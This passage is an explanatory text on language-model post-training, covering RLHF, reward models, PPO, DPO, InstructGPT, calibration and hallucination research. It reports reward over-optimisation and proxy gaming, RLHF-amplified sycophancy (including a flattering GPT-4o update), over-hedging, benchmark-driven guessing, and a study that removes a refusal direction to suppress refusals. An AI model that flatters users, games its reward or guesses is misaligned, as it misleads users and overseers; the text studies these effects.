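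*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The researchers first trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, using 5,000 comparisons in which labelers chose the best of four continuations. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86 to 88% of the time.

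For summarization, by contrast, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Copying kept the summaries accurate. After training, 29 of 30 news summaries made only claims that the article supported, compared with 6 of 30 before. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many labelers just checked for copied text because this was quick. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, members of Ziegler's team agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time, so the training had optimised for a different judgement from the one the researchers wanted.

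Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers more carefully, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labelers agreed with the researchers. When comparing pairs of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. After training on about 65,000 comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion weights wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion weights, length explained about a third of the gap between training on comparisons and training only to imitate.

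### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for millions of responses, far more than people could read, so the reward model stands in for them. Developers usually start from a copy of the language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, r. To connect this number to people's choices, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players:

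P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Both r(A) and r(B) also depend on the prompt. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores 2 points higher, it is 0.88. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice,

L = −log P(preferred response over rejected response)

which is the cross-entropy loss again, with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler chose A and 2.13 if the labeler chose B. Training then moves the two scores apart or together accordingly. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

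A reward model can learn biases that its developers didn't intend. The larger reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues, for example, learned to favour longer summaries. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

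### The KL penalty and the best possible result

A language model that only maximised r would soon write text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores mean little. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a cost for moving away from the starting model. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to a response y, q(y) for the probability under the model in training, and R(y) for the reward. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

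J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p₀(y))

with both sums running over all possible responses. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p₀, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the price of moving.

A little algebra gives the best possible q. Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), both sums fit into one:

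J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)) )

The bottom of this fraction is not a set of probabilities, because it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, which does sum to one. Then

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q from q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when q equals q*. The optimum is therefore

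q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

or, in words, the old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the exponential factor as the evidence.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The better one has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 2, and the other has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the better answer gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, and the other gets a weight of 0.9. Dividing by the total gives the better answer a probability of 0.86. J is then 0.93, compared with 0.20 if the probabilities stay the same and 0.85 if the better answer becomes certain. A larger β leads to a smaller change, so with β = 2 the better answer's probability rises only to 0.23.

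This formula matters to the dispute over whether RLHF elicits abilities or creates them, because at the optimum, RLHF only reweights responses that the starting model could already produce. At β = 0.5, a good answer that starts with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ needs a reward about 23 points higher than its rival's to become equally likely. By comparison, people prefer an answer with a 2-point lead 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal result for a simple task and found that their model was well short of it after 2 million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

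### PPO

Developers cannot list every possible response to compute Z, so they approach the optimum by trial and error. Most early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. In outline, each round has four steps.

1. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts β log(q/p₀) for every token as the KL penalty.
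3. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The difference between the actual and expected reward is the advantage.
4. The algorithm makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how far the model can move in one update, because the scores apply to responses from the model as it was at the start of the round.

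The last step adjusts the model much as instruction tuning does, except that it trains on the model's own response and weights the update by that response's advantage, which can be negative. The model still produces probabilities for the next token, but the reward now determines which continuations become more likely.

### DPO, a shortcut without a reward model

PPO requires several large networks in memory and constant sampling of new text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to avoid both. They solved the formula for the optimum for the reward:

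R(y) = β log(q(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two language models' probabilities for the preferred response A and the rejected response B:

L = −log σ( β log(q(A) / p₀(A)) − β log(q(B) / p₀(B)) )

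where σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−x). In the example above, the better answer rose from 0.1 to 0.86 and the other fell from 0.9 to 0.14. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a difference of 2, which is exactly the difference in reward.

Training with this loss, called direct preference optimisation or DPO, looks much like supervised fine-tuning. It makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so, with larger corrections for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue, in tests on models with up to 6 billion weights. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so the model gets no feedback on the new kinds of response it starts to write during training.

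### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended RLHF from single tasks to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, and took most of their prompts from people trying out earlier versions of the model. Training had three stages, each with its own set of prompts.

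The labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. For another 33,000 prompts, the labelers ranked four to nine of the models' responses. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, which the researchers used to train a reward model with 6 billion weights. The final stage applied PPO to 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining used.

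Labelers preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They also compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with several other versions of GPT-3.

| GPT-3 version compared with InstructGPT (all 175B) | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| No further training | 85% |
| No further training, examples in the prompt | 71% |
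| Fine-tuned on the labelers' own responses | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on FLAN's datasets | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on T0's datasets | 79% |

The FLAN and T0 versions won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against the model fine-tuned on the labelers' responses. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%.

On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also better at meeting explicit constraints, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. When a prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that request, and because InstructGPT had learned to follow even bad instructions, it was more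 toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

These results depend on the preferences of the labelers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia and agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A separate group who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the people who trained it. However, both groups worked for the same agencies and judged prompts that other people had written.

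Over 96% of the fine-tuning data was English, yet InstructGPT often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 listed more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Ouyang and colleagues chose these examples by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeds, and they report that it sometimes answered in English. GPT-3 could also do such tasks with careful prompting. So little French and code in the fine-tuning data can hardly have taught the model these skills, which suggests that it learned them in pretraining and that RLHF taught it to use them when given an instruction.

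InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility, and suspected that this had taught the reward model to favour hedging.

### The alignment tax, and ChatGPT

RLHF lowered the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test questions about a passage; on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can identify plausible continuations; and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". Developers may decide against training a model to behave better if doing so makes it less capable.

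To reduce the loss, they mixed ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text into the PPO updates. The full objective adds a term to the one above,

J(q) + γ × (average log-probability of pretraining text under q)

where γ sets the strength of the mix. This reduced the losses on all the affected tests and brought HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, without lowering the labelers' ratings much. DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed somewhat below GPT-3. Raising β instead worked less well. It cost a lot of reward, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered.

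OpenAI released ChatGPT, the model that made chatbots popular, in November 2022. According to its announcement, the company used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with a newer base model and different data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. Trainers also ranked alternative replies from their conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI used these rankings to train the reward model.

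### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and training against it favours responses that it scores highly, including those it overrates. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers to different degrees against an early reward model and had people judge the results. With more training, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

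Measuring this with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

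gold score = d (a − b log d)

for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Here the curve was d (a − b d), which peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. A curve fitted with n up to 1,000 also predicted the results at n = 60,000.

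The fall in the gold score means that the proxy's errors are larger or more systematic for unusual responses. If the errors were ordinary random noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise. Bigger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty helped less than its role in the theory suggests. In these experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

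DPO has the same weakness, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the form of curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data lets a developer go. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

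√( min(log M, K) )

Moving further from the starting model helps only until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the choice. Because the limit depends on a logarithm, additional data raises it slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 22%. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people, so neither result shows exactly where human approval would start to fall.

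### Sycophancy

People's approval can be a poor guide. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the exponential formula to show how a slight bias in people's comparisons can become a strong one in the model.

For example, suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If labelers' preference for agreement leads the reward model to score it 1 point higher than correction, the optimum at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², so the model agrees 65% of the time. At β = 0.25, it agrees 93% of the time. Shapira and colleagues proved that, in general, agreement increases when it is positively correlated with exp(R/β) among the starting model's responses. Under light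 optimisation, only the average rewards of agreeing and correcting matter, but under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh a better average for corrections. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, this optimisation cannot make it agree. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this shifted the model's behaviour in every setup they tried.

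Tests on assistants are consistent with this mechanism. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that optimising Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly against a model of people's preferences increased some kinds of sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, within days of releasing it. Users found the updated model absurdly flattering, and it praised even bad ideas. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and later that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Since the update combined several changes, it isn't possible to tell from this incident how much of the effect came from that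 reward.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with the user. The penalty would be just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the example, a penalty of 1 point would hold agreement at 20% but not lower it. A developer would still need to know when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming true beliefs. Rewards that a program can check, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), don't depend on approval, but few conversations have answers that a program can check.

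### Loss of variety

Someone who asks for a poem ten times probably wants ten different poems. Suppose the starting model writes each of ten poems with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point above the rest. At the optimum, that poem comes up 45% of the time when the KL penalty has weight β = 0.5, and over 99.9% of the time when β = 0.1. *SuperHF* (2023) points out that without any KL penalty, a model maximizes expected reward by always giving the top-scoring response. The penalty preserves variety among responses with equal scores, but reward models rarely give exactly equal scores.

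Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation results show how far training can narrow a model's behaviour even with a KL penalty. The share of news summaries that began with the same three words as the article rose from 10.4% before RLHF to 77.6% after it. This measures reliance on one strategy across many articles, not how often the model repeats itself when given the same prompt. Fine-tuning on human-written summaries before RLHF kept the figure to 16.6%, but the resulting model used more of its own wording, and only 20 of 30 summaries were accurate, compared with 29 of 30 for the model that copied.

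## What post-training does to knowledge, truthfulness and confidence

InstructGPT invented content about half as often as GPT-3, but a model can make fewer false claims without learning new facts, for instance by keeping closer to the prompt or declining to answer. To find out whether post-training adds knowledge, researchers have to test the same model before and after.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

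In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Some individual scores rose and others fell. A chemistry olympiad paper went from 51.7% to 63.3%, while the SAT writing section went from 90.9% to 84.1%. The chemistry paper has only 60 questions, so its rise represents seven more right answers, which could be chance. OpenAI did not compare the models' written answers, because its method of collecting them probably favoured the model that could follow instructions.

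RLHF had a clearer effect on confidence. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. For example, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two calibration plots from OpenAI's report, which show that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning.

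The training objectives may explain this, because cross-entropy pulls probabilities towards frequencies and a reward for right answers does not. Suppose that on some group of questions the base model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and that A is right 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.1, the exponential formula for the optimum of RLHF raises the probability of A to 0.92, although A is still right only 60% of the time. A remains the first choice, so the exam score stays the same while the calibration gets worse. GPT-4's results fit this pattern, but its reward came largely from human preferences, so the cause may be different.

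Other models show the effect less consistently. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on each separate wording of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), which tested models that take images as well as text, found no consistent change after fine-tuning. On one test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7.5 to 10.5 points for one model and stayed at about 7 for another.

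Overconfident probabilities can still be informative. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GPT-4o did on 22.7%. A correction fitted afterwards to such scores brought the average calibration error below 5% on most of the paper's tests. The correction works only if the scores still distinguish likely answers from unlikely ones.

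### Comparing the two models from the inside

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same changes in the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and with the developer's finished "Instruct" version.

For facts, Du and colleagues used a variant of causal tracing in which a false statement replaces the noisy prompt. They copied vectors, one at a time, from a run on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a run on a false one that differs only in the city. They then measured how far each copy moved the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", which gave a map of the layers and tokens that affect the verdict. On seven sets of statements, including one of facts taken from fine-tuning data, the maps for Llama's base and Instruct versions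 had correlations of 0.98 or higher. However, before comparing the maps, they set the lower half of each map's range to zero and sorted the rest into ten steps, which hides small differences. As with earlier tracing experiments, the maps also don't prove where a fact is stored.

They then copied vectors from one model into the other. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently kept the base model's way of representing these facts and added something the base model could not use.

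The next comparison concerned a "truthfulness direction". To find one, Du and colleagues gave the model many true and false statements and recorded the vector h at the last token, in a layer where the difference was strong. The direction is the difference between two averages:

t = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

If vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, t would be (2, 0), so only the first number would separate true from false. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A simple classifier, called a probe, estimates the probability that a new statement is true as σ(h · t), where σ is the function used in DPO's loss.

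To test whether the direction persists after post-training, the researchers computed t from the base model and applied it to vectors from the Instruct model. This probe classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for a probe built from the Instruct model itself. Across six topics, the base probe's accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below the Instruct probe's to 3.8 points above it. The researchers computed each direction from the other five topics, so the probes had not simply learned facts about the topic being tested.

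Adding the direction t to the Instruct model's vectors also makes the model more likely to label a false statement "TRUE", and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Du and colleagues found that the Instruct model's own direction produced 62 to 88% of the largest possible change, depending on the topic, and the base model's direction produced 66 to 90%. So the internal distinction between true and false statements largely predates post-training, at least for short, unambiguous statements like these.

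Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from the average vectors for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed it from the model's vectors on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones. These are the percentages of requests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused, judged by phrases such as "I can't" at the start of the response:

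| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct model | 1 | 100 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36 | 98 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect here. In the model with only supervised fine-tuning, adding it caused the model to refuse 85% of harmless requests, though removing it changed nothing. The base model also refused 21% of harmful requests. Some refusal behaviour therefore exists before post-training, but post-training seems to build much of the mechanism the finished model uses.

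Finally, Du and colleagues looked for the cause of the change in confidence. They examined entropy neurons, which are units in the last feed-forward layer that have large weights but hardly affect which token ranks first. These neurons mostly affect how spread out the probabilities are, much like the temperature setting. If post-training made models overconfident by changing these neurons, the neurons should differ between the base and post-trained models. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar properties, and left the cause open.

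### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Developers could still try to add facts by fine-tuning. Training a base model on answers it does not know might teach it those answers, or it might teach it to state things without any basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

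They first had to find out what the model knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 17 answers per prompt, one made of the most likely tokens and 16 sampled at random. Facts fell into four groups:

- **Highly known** (24%): the most likely answer was right with every prompt.
- **Maybe known** (23%): the most likely answer was right with some prompts.
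- **Weakly known** (17%): only sampled answers were ever right.
- **Unknown** (36%): no answer was right.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions concerned other facts, so the training answers could not help directly. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its performance on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples barely changed the results. With further training, the model learned the unknown examples too, and its test accuracy fell.

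A simple equation fitted this well, explaining 86% of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data learned, known facts) − 8.3 × (share of data learned, unknown facts)

When the model learns another tenth of its training set, accuracy drops by about 0.8 points if those facts were unknown to it beforehand and rises by about 0.7 points if they were known. Training on unknown answers to questions about where places are could also lower accuracy on other kinds of question, such as who founded a company.

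In another experiment, each fine-tuning set contained facts from one group only. These are percentages of correct answers on the test:

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | All questions, best point | All questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
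| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

In the last row, after 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half the questions in the last column wrong, though before fine-tuning it had answered all of them correctly with every prompt. If fine-tuning only taught the answer format, as the superficial alignment hypothesis suggests, highly known facts should have worked as well as any. But the first two rows show that training on less certain facts gave better results. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows, and that this involves more than style.

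The study tested only one model, on short factual questions, because sorting the facts alone took more than 15 million answers. Meta still took the findings into account for Llama 3 by choosing instruction-tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Bad habits or interference

Researchers have proposed different explanations for why learning one fact can damage another. Gekhman and colleagues favoured a behavioural explanation, that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to produce answers without support from its stored knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause is interference between similar facts.

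They first repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

To separate the explanations, the researchers taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds should cause damage if the model was picking up a habit of answering without knowledge, and the damage should grow with the number of facts of either kind if the model was running short of storage. After a million facts with the blended names, accuracy on real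 places had dropped by 39 points. With random codes, it never dropped by more than 4 points, however many facts the model was taught.

The researchers also replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with code-like tokens. Fine-tuning on 10,000 facts then lowered the score by 7.2 points with one token replaced and 3.8 with two, compared with 10.3 for the full names and 2.1 for the codes. The drop was larger when the base model's vectors for the labels, measured before fine-tuning, were more similar to its vectors for real cities.

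As in fact editing, an update for one input also changes the output for similar inputs. For example, training a model to say that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Using a random code instead of a city name gives an equally strong push, but in a direction that few real cities share.

This evidence makes interference a likely cause, though not necessarily the only one. The experiment with invented names covered only one kind of fact, which country a place is in, and doesn't directly explain why unknown places would harm answers about company founders. Kaplan and colleagues also note that interference could damage the process of recall and leave the fact itself intact in the weights.

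One remedy is to add a penalty, similar to the KL penalty in RLHF, that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself made after one pass on known facts. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, because the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers reduced accuracy on old facts as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

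The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's training set, the small Qwen model's accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model's. With the added penalty, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the base model's, and a judge model rated the responses slightly higher than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

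### Why a base model has to make some things up

Unknown facts in the fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation, since base models also state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that some errors follow from pretraining itself, even on text that contains no false statements. They base this on a comparison between generating valid text and telling valid text from invalid.

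Suppose there are E plausible but false texts. A test of telling valid texts from false ones contains equal numbers of each, with the valid texts drawn as often as they occur in the training text and the false ones drawn at random. A program can use any language model to take this test by accepting a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E.

1. Let s be the share of false texts that the program wrongly accepts. There are s × E of them, and the model gives each a probability above 1/E, so it generates one of them with a probability of at least s.
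2. Let v be the share of valid texts that the program wrongly rejects. A calibrated model gives a total probability of v to all texts at or below the threshold. At most V/E of this can belong to valid texts, because there are only V of them and each has at most 1/E. The remainder, at least v − V/E, belongs to false texts.
3. The false texts in the first step lie above the threshold and those in the second do not, so their probabilities add up to at least s + v − V/E.

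The program's error rate on the test is (s + v)/2, because half the texts are of each kind. This gives

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

where δ is the amount by which the model departs from calibration at the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the cross-entropy loss.

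The bound matters for facts such as birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny, and no pattern helps a model judge a date it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such cases arise using Alan Turing's idea that the chance of the next item in a sample being new is about equal to the share of items seen exactly once so far. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday isn't in the text at all. A calibrated model states a date for such people as often as the text does, and the date is nearly always wrong.

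The exact floor is the share of facts seen once, minus δ, minus 2/364 (for birthdays), minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a share of 20% and δ = 0, the floor is about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million. The theorem assumes that the facts are random and that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so it doesn't give an error rate for a chatbot whose users ask mostly about famous people.

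*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable for every model. Its main proof lists all possible models and defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's on the second, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. But this truth is constructed only to contradict the list, and the proof counts "I don't know" as an error. A further theorem, that every model fails on infinitely many questions, rests on a faulty proof, which selects models by the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to inevitability, a program that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated to ordinary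 text. Their bound implies that any model that avoids such errors must lose this kind of calibration, so a departure from the base model's probabilities isn't always a defect.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the usual tests. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses, getting 10 right and making 30 false statements.

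| Points for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 60 | 40 |
| −3 | 60 | −20 |

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can never lower the expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

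They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. Because the instructions state the threshold, one model can do well at every setting by answering more or less often.

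The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim that benchmarks cause hallucinations is less certain. It depends on developers training and selecting models for high scores on these tests, and Kalai and colleagues surveyed scoring rules but didn't train models under different ones. Three levels of credit are also crude, because they treat a slightly wrong date like a dangerous medical error and don't suit a long biography with one false sentence. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

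### Training a model to answer "I don't know"

As a remedy, Gekhman and colleagues took a fine-tuning set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". At the best point in training, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The version trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. After 50 passes through the data, the relabelled version answered slightly fewer questions but still got 61.8% of them right, while the other version's accuracy had dropped to 38.8%.

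As shares of all the questions, the results at the best point show the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The relabelled model made well under half as many false statements as the other model, but it would rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, it would score about 14 and the other model −14. The training made it more honest on some questions but too cautious on others, where it didn't give answers it could have got right.

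Teaching abstention may also affect other refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety in three models and in versions of them with extra refusal training. They wrote 213 sets of matched prompts, for example requests about an invented person, a real person's private data and something harmless. For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction by subtracting the vectors for the answerable prompts from those for the prompts that should be refused. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical). A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 81 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals,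 where guessing gives 50%.

Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so these figures describe successful refusals but don't measure how often refusals succeed. The overlap may still matter for training. When the researchers taught the models to decline unanswerable questions first and harmful requests second, the models learned both and kept most of their general ability. In the reverse order, the models still refused harmful requests, but they lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly.

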